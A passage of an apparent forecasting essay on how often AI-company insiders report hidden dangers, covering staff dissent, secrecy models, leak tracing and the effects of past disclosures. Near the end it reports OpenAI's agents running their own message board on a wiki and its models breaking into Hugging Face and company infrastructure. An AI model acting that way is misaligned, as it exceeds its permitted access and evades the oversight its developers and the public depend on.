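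Two senior colleagues quickly agreed with Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, Marks said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

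In Hirschman's terms, all four men spoke up, but only Coxon left. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* attributes the difference to whether each man thought the argument about rivals was a good enough reason to keep working there. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan comes closest to whistleblowing, but he was judging the state of the research, not revealing a particular event or document that the company had hidden.

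These three make up about 0.06% of Anthropic's staff, compared with the 9.8% who signed "Pacing the Frontier" alongside their chief executive. The three may not have decided independently. Lichtenberg describes research on how people copy choices they see others make, and Hubinger's post may have made it easier for the others to agree.

### The argument for staying

The case for staying is that a safety-minded employee can do more good inside the company than outside it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a version of this argument when he joined Anthropic. He thought the company might be the best place for him, partly because he could help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Someone who resigns gives up that influence, and their replacement may care less about safety. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, predicts that as worried staff leave, the enthusiasts who remain will go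 faster.

One objection is that staff at every company can say the same about their rivals, but they can't all work for the most responsible company. Alberto points out that OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind from winning, and Anthropic's founders wanted to stop OpenAI. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

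A more serious objection, for a forecaster, is that this reasoning may never favor reporting. Suppose a researcher believes that staying another year will lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and that reporting a problem now would lower it by 0.002. If reporting carries a 30% risk of dismissal, the expected loss of influence is 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 points, so the researcher keeps quiet. If AI becomes twice as dangerous, both benefits plausibly double, and the researcher still keeps quiet. Hirschman noticed something similar among US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. As things got worse, they felt a greater need to stay and prevent something even worse.

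The objection goes slightly too far, because the same calculation can favour reporting. If the risk of dismissal is 15%, the expected loss is only 0.0015 points and the researcher should report. An anonymous channel could lower the risk further. The argument is also mainly against leaving, and most people who report a problem internally don't have to leave. Its main weakness is that researchers have to estimate their own influence while having a large financial interest in concluding that they should stay. They would find it harder to move their threshold later if they decided in advance what evidence would make them act, such as a hidden test result or a broken promise about a release. Forecasters should assign a higher probability of reporting to someone who has told colleagues about such a threshold than to someone who says only that they would leave "if things got bad enough".

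### Whether open debate replaces external reports

Open debate inside a company could reduce external reports, because staff who can raise a concern and get an answer have less need of a regulator or journalist. It could also increase them by making it normal to voice concerns, so that someone who speaks to an outsider no longer feels like a traitor.

The best support for the first prediction comes from company hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer major lawsuits. These companies also had fewer whistleblower reports to regulators, according to *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, Welch's summary for NAVEX, which supplied the data.

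Stubben and Welch argued in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) that a high number of internal reports is a sign that managers are trying to address problems early, and not necessarily that the company has more of them. That is plausible, but good managers could cause both more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits. If so, persuading staff at a badly run company to use the hotline would achieve less. NAVEX also sells hotlines, so it has an interest in this conclusion. And a hotline report about theft or harassment usually has an obvious remedy, whereas a researcher who thinks the whole company is moving too fast may be heard politely without anything changing.

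The federal survey gives some independent support. Employees who thought their agency was fair, or who said it had taught them about whistleblowing, were more likely to keep their reports internal. Loyalty and concern for others had no significant effect on the choice of channel. Of the 359 people who reported externally, 272 (76%) had also reported internally. This fits the usual pattern of reporting internally before externally, though the survey did not record which report came first.

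Events at OpenAI in the autumn give weaker support to the second prediction. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Eleven weeks later, sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic described worrying test results to a journalist. Open concern among leaders had not stopped the disclosures and may have encouraged them. But the models had also become more alarming, which could explain both the leaders' concern and the disclosures. OpenAI had meanwhile dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, so employees who could discuss risk in general were not free to share the details.

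Both predictions could be right about different acts. Open debate probably increases public dissent, because staff learn that they can safely state an opinion. It probably reduces external reports of specific facts only when managers act on what they hear. A forecaster can tell which effect is stronger by checking whether new sources first complained internally without success or came forward soon after senior staff spoke publicly.

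Outside compliance reviews, which Anthropic has committed to commissioning, could give staff another way to raise concerns. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. It also warns that staff may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. This seems most likely among people who think bad findings would help a less careful rival.

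### Comparing Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

It is tempting to read each company's culture from its number of clear press cases between March 2025 and February 2026.

| Company | Signs of how staff treat concerns | Clear press cases | What else could explain the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Senior staff agreed publicly with a departing critic | 0 | Fewer staff than OpenAI; belief that exposure would help rivals |
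| OpenAI | The chief scientist warned publicly about the pace; the company dismissed three researchers | 2 | More staff and more press attention |
| xAI | Safety staff at X and xAI repeatedly warned managers; a former engineer alleges retaliation | 3 | Many annotation workers saw shocking material |

Anthropic's count of zero could easily be due to chance. Using the earlier headcount estimates for that year, we would expect 1.3 to 1.7 cases if Anthropic's staff had gone to the press at OpenAI's rate, with an 18% to 27% chance of seeing none.

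Whether xAI's rate of cases really differs from OpenAI's depends on xAI's headcount, which outsiders don't know well. If xAI had 1,000 staff, the chance of three or more cases would be only 1.4% at OpenAI's lower rate. If it had 3,000, the chance would be 32% at OpenAI's higher rate. Even a real difference would not show that xAI's staff were less loyal, since they may have had more to report. The evidence about xAI's culture also comes largely from the disclosures and a lawsuit, so using it to explain the disclosures would be circular.

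Anthropic tries to select for commitment to its mission. Its interviewers ask applicants about putting the mission ahead of the share price, and one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Chief executive Dario Amodei has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The interview is a weak filter if applicants can guess the preferred answer, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. It also can't show whether an applicant's commitment to the mission would lead them to report the company or to protect it.

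### Putting loyalty into a forecast

The federal results suggest roughly how much to adjust a forecast of internal reports. Suppose 40% of AI staff who witness a problem would report it internally if they were like federal employees. The share rises to 47% if they score one point higher on concern for others, falls to 37% if they score one point higher on loyalty, and rises to 44% if they score one point higher on both. For the forty employees who know about the omitted finding, that means 15 to 19 internal reports instead of 16. Loyalty alone therefore justifies only a small change to the forecast.

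For reports to regulators and journalists, even the direction of loyalty's effect is uncertain, so it seems better to keep the central estimate unchanged and widen the range by about a third on each side.

Named public dissent should be forecast at a separate rate. At least five Anthropic employees criticised the company's course or agreed with such criticism in the first 11 months of 2026: Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from the safeguards team in February with a warning that "the world is in peril". Anthropic's staff worked about 4,200 person-years in that time, so the rate was roughly 1.2 dissenters per 1,000 person-years. Four of the five spoke within days of one another, so a forecast for 2027 should give substantial probability both to almost no named dissent and to a burst of ten or more dissenters.

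## Small groups and the risk of being identified

Law, money, visas and loyalty all affect *p*, the chance that any one insider reports. The forecast for a single incident also depends on *n*, the number of people who know about it. The formula used earlier for the chance of at least one report, if they decide independently, is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one person stays silent, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that everyone does.

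| People who know | *p* = 0.2% | *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 33% |
| 200 | 33% | 98% |

Two of the results match because, when *p* is small, the answer depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, the expected number of reports. A tenfold overestimate of the number of witnesses therefore distorts the answer about as much as a tenfold overestimate of their willingness to report.

### When colleagues act together

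Colleagues don't decide independently, because they hear the same explanation from the same manager and see what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose managers have frightened everyone into silence in half of all teams, and each person in the other teams has a 4% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 33% to 28% for a group of 20, and from 98% to 50% for a group of 200. The formula's error is much larger for the large group because extra witnesses don't help if the same fear silences all of them.

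One report can also prompt others, since a journalist with one source usually looks for a second. Mills had more than two dozen sources for a single story.

A forecaster estimating the chance of at least one disclosure should use the rate of separate cases rather than the rate of individual sources. The seven clear press cases had at least 54 sources among roughly 17,500 staff. For a group of 200 typical employees, the rate of sources gives a 46% chance of at least one disclosure in a year, while the rate of cases gives 8%. The 8% is much closer to the truth because most of the 54 sources joined a story that others were also telling.

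Reports may cluster over longer periods too. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 67% of cases involved an organisation with an earlier whistleblowing case, and at least 53% involved one with a later case. This is only weak evidence that one report leads to another, because most of these organisations were so large that we would expect repeat cases anyway.

### How long groups keep secrets

The best-known model of how long a secret lasts comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing. He assumed that everyone involved tries to keep the secret, that leaks happen independently, that any single leak exposes it, and that no outsider discovers it. If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* of exposing it per year, the chance that it has come out after *t* years is

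L = 1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

The part in the inner brackets is the at-least-one formula for a single year, and the rest extends it over *t* years. To estimate *p*, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed each had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People counted | Years kept | Exposures per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
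| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, only 42 could.

These rates are not much use for predicting disclosure at an AI company. For the forty employees who know about the omitted finding, the lowest rate gives a 0.016% chance that one of them exposes it within a year, and the FBI rate gives 1%. OpenAI's exit agreements, with one disclosure in about 1,000 person-years, suggest about 4%. The highest forecast is roughly 240 times the lowest.

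Much of the problem comes from the head counts. Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, though he accepted that far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, the rate would be 100 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that an institution's size is not even a rough guide to how many people know its secrets. He also objects that Grimes counted only 25 years for Tuskegee, starting in 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment. Doctors had deceived the men since 1932, and counting the full 40 years would lower the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to 2.6 per million.

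Hagen's other main criticism is that one leak often isn't enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed in 2006 that the company was helping the NSA collect data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Little changed until Edward Snowden released documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Grimes's *p* is therefore the chance that someone successfully exposes a secret, which is lower than the chance that they report it.

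Estimating the rate of exposure only from secrets that came out causes an error in the other direction. If 100 secrets are each known to 50 people, and each person has a 0.05% chance per year of exposing theirs, about 22 will come out within ten years, taking 4.8 years on average. Applying Grimes's method to that average gives a rate of 0.31%, six times too high. If the true rate were ten times lower, only two or three secrets would come out, but they would take about five years on average, so the estimate would still be 0.30%. The estimate depends far more on how long the forecaster has been watching than on how often people expose secrets.

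Grimes acknowledged that this bias was possible, but thought his large head counts more than made up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check without knowing how many secrets have never come out. Ross adds in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind can't rule out secrets kept by a small group that never needs to recruit anyone else. A suppressed test result could easily be such a secret.

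The formula also has a mathematical flaw. When the group shrinks over time, it lets the chance that a secret has already come out fall, which is impossible. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in a comment titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, and the journal's editor agreed, though the results for groups of constant size were unaffected. Grimes (2021) corrected the flaw in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* but kept the lowest rate from 2016, converted to a weekly one.

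The formula also uses the chance of at least one leak in a period where it should use the expected number of leaks, so its results depend on the length of the period. For 886,640 drug company staff, it gives a 95% chance of exposure after 45 weeks when calculated weekly, but after about three years when calculated yearly. The chance and the expected number are almost equal for a few dozen people, so a forecaster can ignore this problem for a group that small at an AI company.

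At an AI company, the number of people who know a secret usually grows, because those who leave still remember it. If ten of the forty employees leave each year and ten new people learn about the omitted finding, 70 people know by the fourth year. At a 0.1% chance per person per year, the chance of a disclosure over four years is 20%, compared with 15% if the number stayed at forty.

### Tracing a disclosure

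A small group also changes *p*, because it is easier to work out who spoke. According to AIWI, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven when the company closed it. If only three people knew something in a disclosure, a manager guessing at random has a one in three chance of naming the right person. An anonymous channel, such as the one SB 53 requires, can withhold the author's name, but in a team that small the contents may still identify the author.

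Companies can search internal records to narrow down who leaked information. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 report by The Information, based on one person familiar with the matter. OpenAI's security team reportedly gives news articles about the company's internal affairs to a custom ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. It finds files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

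It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Neither The Decoder nor AIWI includes a response from the company. AIWI reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency, and that legal scholars raised questions under California labour law.

Former OpenAI employees told Palazzolo that everyone at the company constantly used Slack to discuss their work (*The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*). If so, a search of Slack would cover most of what staff know. It could show who had access to something, but not who passed it on. If eight people could open a file and one of them leaked it, the other seven would also be suspects, so all eight have a reason to discourage one another from talking to reporters.

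The tool could deter people even if it never identifies anyone, because employees respond to the risk they believe they face. The effect should be strongest for disclosures to journalists, because its search starts from a published article. A confidential report to a regulator usually produces no article, so some insiders may choose a regulator instead.

OpenAI acts on leak investigations. It dismissed three researchers in October 2026 after an internal security investigation, according to The News International's *OpenAI fires workers over mishandling sensitive data* (2026). It is unknown whether the investigators used the custom ChatGPT.

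An accusation of leaking can also follow a concern that someone raised openly. Fortune (2024) reported that after a hacker broke into OpenAI's systems, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. In The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information and that the decision was politically motivated. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Colleagues can't easily tell who is right, and those who believe Aschenbrenner may hesitate to write to the board themselves.

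In the 2010 federal survey cited earlier, 58% of the employees who reported something were not identified as the source. These risks make that figure too high for small AI teams, since many of those employees worked in large agencies and reported waste that plenty of colleagues could see. For anonymous disclosures to the press, it seems reasonable to lower *p* by 20% to 50% when fewer than ten people know the fact, though that range is a judgement.

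### Whether people in small groups feel more responsible

On the other hand, people may be more willing to act when nobody else will. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with recorded voices they believed were other students, one of whom seemed to have a seizure. Of the participants who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

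Under the at-least-one formula, these results imply an 86% chance that at least one of two listeners helps (62% each) and an 84% chance that at least one of five does (31% each). The chance for one listener alone is 85%, so extra witnesses made almost no difference to whether anyone helped.

The students faced an obvious emergency and had nothing to lose by helping, while an AI researcher may have an ambiguous test result and millions of dollars in shares to lose. The students also had to decide within minutes and could not consult each other. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that other bystanders did less to discourage people from helping when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Having more people know about an ambiguous AI risk might therefore do little to make a report more likely, as each person waits to see whether anyone else is worried.

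The table compares three assumptions, starting from forty people who each have a 0.5% chance of going to a regulator.

| Assumption | 5 people know | 40 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size has no effect on *p* | 2.5% | 18% | 63% |
| Responsibility fully offsets group size, as in the experiment | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Fear of being traced halves *p* in the small group and is low enough in the large one to double it | 1.2% | 18% | 87% |

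For a group of five, the highest forecast is about 15 times the lowest. The best assumption probably depends on the channel. People who report a problem to their manager usually give their names, so traceability matters less and responsibility matters more, particularly for the person who ran the test. Raising *p* by 20% to 100% seems reasonable for internal reports when fewer than ten people know about the problem. For reports to a regulator, the two effects may roughly cancel, so the first row is a sensible central forecast.

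Members of a small group are also more likely to be recognised experts. A regulator is more likely to believe the engineer who ran a test than someone who heard about it from a colleague, and an engineer who expects to be believed has more reason to report. But expertise is often not enough. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed flaws in the FBI's forensic tests, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them. Drake and Binney also had inside knowledge of the National Security Agency, but Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where they failed because he had proof. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to whether an insider has documents than to their job title.

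### Fewer human witnesses

A company can reduce the number of witnesses without frightening anyone by compartmentalising a project, so that each person knows only the part they need. Suppose forty employees work in separate teams whose results each look harmless, and only three managers see the whole picture. If each person who understands the problem has a 0.5% chance of going to a regulator, the chance of at least one report falls from 18% to 1.5%. It may be even lower, because the three managers may themselves have made the decision that ought to be reported.

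AI companies also have a good safety reason to compartmentalise, because it makes models and research harder to steal. If OpenAI had responded to Aschenbrenner's memo by restricting access to its secrets, it would have addressed his concern but left fewer people able to report other dangers.

AI agents could have a similar effect as they take over more of the work. If 12 people used to run a safety test and two people now supervise agents that run it, the chance of at least one report to a regulator falls from 6% to 1%, assuming the same 0.5% chance that each person reports.

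The total number of reports need not fall. Suppose the same 12 people now supervise six tests at a time, with two people on each, instead of all working on one. The expected number of reports across the company stays the same if each test is as likely as before to reveal a problem and the supervisors notice as much as they did when they ran the tests themselves. It is doubtful that they will notice as much, because someone who reads an agent's summary may never see the result that would have worried them. So it seems wise to lower the forecast for any particular incident by more than the forecast for the company as a whole.

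Human witnesses matter most before a model's release, when, as Transformer points out, many catastrophic risks could already have emerged. Agents that reach the internet can leave traces that outsiders find. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents ran their own message board on a German wiki. Researchers thought employees had probably noticed and shut the agents down, but OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose the episode. Outsiders would have no such evidence if an agent misbehaved entirely inside the company's own systems.

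Outside reviewers can replace some of the missing witnesses if the company lets them see enough. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. According to Fortune, OpenAI set the terms of the review, gave the researchers a few days in its offices and limited the review to events from roughly the week of the breach. The researchers did not review a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week, so the public still depended on employees to report anything troubling about it.

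## What a report changes

An employee can report a hidden danger without changing anything. In the earlier example, insiders made about two reports a year and recipients acted on 30% of them. Splitting that 30% into separate steps is useful because each step can fail for a different reason.

For a report to make a difference, the recipient has to understand it, have the power to do something about it, and use that power. The company then has to change more, or sooner, than it would have anyway. Suppose recipients understand 75% of reports, have power over 80% of the problems they understand, and act on half of those. They then act on 30% of all reports. If 40% of those actions lead to a change that wouldn't have happened anyway, or not as soon, two reports a year produce 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24 changes a year, or about one every four years.

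Two financial scandals show how regulators can fail to act on warnings of fraud. Harry Markopolos told the SEC about Bernie Madoff's fraud five times over nine years, and later wrote that nobody would listen until it was far too late. In Germany, people accused the payments company Wirecard of false accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016. According to *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021), the financial regulator pursued the accusers instead of the company, which admitted in 2020 that it could not find $2 billion. Both regulators had the power to investigate, so giving them more power would not have fixed the problem.

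### Penalties in cases with whistleblowers

Finance has the best evidence on what whistleblowers add once a regulator gets involved. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, studied enforcement actions the SEC and Justice Department had brought since 2002. They looked for employees who had reported wrongdoing at the same companies, mostly through retaliation complaints to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Of the 658 actions, 22.5% involved a whistleblower, according to the finance magazine CFO.

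ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) gives the predicted outcomes:

| Outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

These figures cover only cases that ended in a penalty or sentence of that kind. Call and colleagues advised caution about the size of the figures because a few very large penalties strongly affect the averages.

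Estimates of a whistleblower's effect can change a lot between an early draft and the published version. In their 2015 draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues used 1,133 enforcement actions going back to 1978 and estimated that a whistleblower added $77 million to a company's penalty. The published estimate was about $22 million. The estimate for prison sentences barely changed, from 21.6 extra months to 19.4.

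A whistleblower's effect on how long a case takes depends on which stage is measured. In the draft, cases with whistleblowers took about ten months longer overall. In the published version, regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, but proceedings tended to last longer when the whistleblower came forward after an investigation had started.

Serious cases may attract more whistleblowers, so whistleblowers might not have caused the larger penalties. For example, 100 enforcement actions might include 20 serious ones with fines of $100 million each and 80 minor ones with fines of $5 million each. If whistleblowers came forward in half of the serious cases and a tenth of the minor ones, and had no effect on any fine, the average fine would still be about $58 million with a whistleblower and $17 million without. The ratio between those averages is about 3.5, the same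 as the ratio for company penalties in the study.

Call and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the harm done, how widespread the complicity was, the company's cooperation and several other factors regulators consider when setting penalties. The difference remained, but researchers can't fully measure how shocking a case looked to the people inside it, so part of the difference could still come from selection. Call and colleagues also couldn't see whether the SEC or the Justice Department had used what the OSHA complainants knew.

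The study covers only cases in which regulators took action, so it can't show how often a report leads to action. In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the complaint came after an investigation had begun, so it could have started the investigation in only 13. The findings therefore apply much better to an AI insider who helps with an existing investigation than to one who reports something officials don't know about.

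They fit even less well when no rule was broken. Accounting rules say what a company must report, and regulators can compare the accounts with the company's records. If an AI company legally shortens its safety tests, it faces no fine, however good the insider's evidence is. Even a clear violation of SB 53 carries a maximum fine of $1 million, which is small next to the extra $22 million in the study.

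### Whether reports deter misconduct

Even without a fine, a report can also change what companies do. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies that had faced whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that had not. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the accused companies and stayed lower for at least two years after the year of the allegation. According to POGO, the sample had 317 listed companies whose employees complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010.

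Some of that fall might have happened anyway. Employees are most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst, and a company will often do better the year after its worst. Comparison with control companies reduces this problem only if their misconduct was equally bad.

Berger and Lee studied the threat of whistleblowing rather than actual allegations. The SEC's reward programme began in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act and applied to almost every listed company at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. But some states already had laws that rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state, and these laws could cover fraud at companies in which a state pension fund held shares. Berger and Lee compared companies that first faced such rewards in 2011 with companies that had faced them for years.

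The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, compared with the others. It had also fallen by 11.5% when companies first became exposed to the state laws, and the fall was greater where the rewards were larger. Berger and Lee combined the midpoint of their range, 17%, with a separate estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud. On those figures, the programme prevents fraud at about 1.9% of large listed companies.

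This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies with and without whistleblowers, because employees' decisions to report did not determine which companies became exposed. But nobody can observe all fraud, so Berger and Lee used a score that estimates the chance of manipulation from patterns in a company's accounts. A company that learned to make its accounts look normal would also seem to have improved.

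Deterrence can be worth far more than the money recovered. Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe a study by Jetson Leder-Luis of four whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. He compared spending on the treatments in each lawsuit with spending on a weighted mix of similar treatments. Over five years the lawsuits saved more than $18 billion, on average 6.7 times what the defendants paid to settle. These were big, successful cases, so a typical tip will save much less.

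Some of the deterrence found in the finance studies probably carries over to AI companies where a rule exists and a penalty would hurt, as with a listed company's statements to investors. It is less likely to carry over to violations of SB 53, which has small penalties and no rewards. For those violations, a reduction of 0% to 5% seems a more reasonable guess than 12% to 22%. For dangers that break no law, managers mainly have publicity to fear, and the finance studies don't measure the effect of publicity separately.

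Companies can also avoid violations by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, the new framework is weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. It omits the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical abilities, and it applies mostly to models released to outsiders, whereas the older one also covers models used only inside the company. An employee who reports a breach of the older framework may therefore no longer be reporting a breach of SB 53, unless the company also misled the public.

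### What followed each AI disclosure

It is easy to overestimate impact by crediting a disclosure with everything that happened afterwards. To judge whether a disclosure led to a particular change, it helps to ask how soon the change came, whether the people who made it mentioned the disclosure, and what else could have caused it.

| Disclosure | What followed | Time between them | Evidence that the disclosure caused it |
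|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms, May 2024 | The company withdrew them | Under two weeks | Strong |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Meta deleted the passages | Days or weeks, before publication | Strong |
| Same | Senate inquiry; letter from 44 attorneys general | 1 day; 11 days | Fairly strong |
| Same | Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters | 5 months | Weak |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | Federal bill; SB 53 | 11 months; 15 months | Plausible but unproven |
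| Complaint to the SEC, June 2024 | No known enforcement | – | None |
| OpenAI's shortened safety tests, April 2025 | No clear change | – | None |

According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Daniel Kokotajlo within three hours of Vox publishing its article about the exit terms on 17 May 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that six days after the Vox article, the company told former staff it would not cancel their vested equity. OpenAI had used the terms for about seven years. If it had been equally likely to drop them in any week of that period, the chance of it doing so in the week after the article would have been about 0.3%.

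An executive said OpenAI had already been working on a fix. Even if that is true, the exposure almost certainly sped it up. No regulator was involved, but current employees had been complaining about the terms, and the company depended on those employees. OpenAI also gave up little by changing the terms, so this case is weak evidence about whether exposure could make a company delay a valuable model. Anthropic later said it had been removing similar terms from its own agreements since 1 June, nine days after OpenAI's message.

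Meta made its first change before Reuters published its report. *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report* (Singh, 2025) relays Meta's admission that it deleted the passages on romantic chats with children after receiving questions from Reuters. A forecaster who counts only changes made after publication would miss this.

The official reactions also refer directly to the leak. The day after the story, Senator Josh Hawley announced that his subcommittee would investigate. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded every draft of the rules and documents showing who had approved them. The 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and 12 other companies on 25 August. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), they cited the Meta documents, but also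 cases in which other chatbots had allegedly encouraged suicide and murder. They might eventually have written a similar letter without the leak, so the evidence is only fairly strong.

The disclosure accounts for less and less of what came later. On 29 August, Meta said it was training its systems not to flirt with minors or discuss self-harm with them, and was temporarily limiting which AI characters minors could use. In September, three parents testified to the subcommittee about harm to their children, and Hawley wrote that their testimony had widened the investigation (*Hawley Letter to Meta*, 2025). When Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, it was under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Texas attorney general. It was also about to go on trial in New Mexico, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from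 its AI chatbot characters* (2026). The disclosure may have contributed to all of these events, but nobody can say how much.

The case that the Right to Warn letter influenced legislation rests mainly on timing and subject matter. William Saunders, a signatory, asked the Senate for whistleblower protections in September 2024, and both SB 53 and the federal bill contain them. However, SB 53 built on SB 1047, which had its own whistleblower provisions and was already under consideration by California legislators when the letter appeared. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing both texts, but says in the same announcement that the direct link is unknown. The federal bill has not changed the law, so it has had no impact so far, even if the letter inspired it.

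Disclosures about reduced testing have had the least visible effect. In April 2025, people revealed that OpenAI had shortened its tests, and said it had tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. They recalled that testers of an earlier model had found its dangerous abilities only two months into a six-month evaluation. No official inquiry or policy change can be clearly traced to their warning. OpenAI may have made improvements privately, but a forecaster can't count those.

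Several links were weaker than in the Meta case. It is easy to understand why a chatbot should not flirt with a child, but even experts disagree about how long a safety test should take. In the Meta case, Reuters had a document that Meta confirmed was genuine. State attorneys general have long experience of protecting children, but in April 2025 no American official had clear authority over the length of a safety test.

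Of the seven clear press cases between March 2025 and February 2026, only the Meta rules case has at least fairly strong evidence of an effect. That is 14%, with a 95% range from under 1% to 58%. AIWI found some change at the company in all six of its named cases, but 100% is far too high a base rate because cases with a visible outcome are easier to find and more interesting to write about.

### The complaint to the SEC

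The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI is the best-documented AI report to a regulator, though little is known about what the SEC did in response. The whistleblowers, who filed it in June, argued that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. A letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July described them only as "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

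The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Washington Post could not establish whether that meant an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Five senators then asked Sam Altman to confirm that OpenAI would remove any remaining provisions that penalised employees for raising concerns. In August, Grassley asked the company to list every SEC investigation it had faced since 2023, with the basis and outcome of each. Nearly two years after the complaint, AIWI knew of no public action by the SEC.

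This silence is weaker evidence against enforcement than it looks, because the SEC usually keeps investigations confidential. Suppose such a complaint has a 20% chance of leading to a public case, and half of those cases become public within two years. After two years of silence, the chance of a public case is still 11%.

The complaint also can't have caused the withdrawal of the exit terms, which came first. It may have helped prompt OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy that October, since the policy states that employees can report to agencies such as the SEC. It probably had more effect in Congress than at the SEC. The whistleblowers gave Grassley's office a copy of their letter, and he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May. But Grassley has promoted whistleblower laws for decades and might have introduced a similar bill even if the whistleblowers hadn't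 contacted his office.

### Changes that needed no whistleblower

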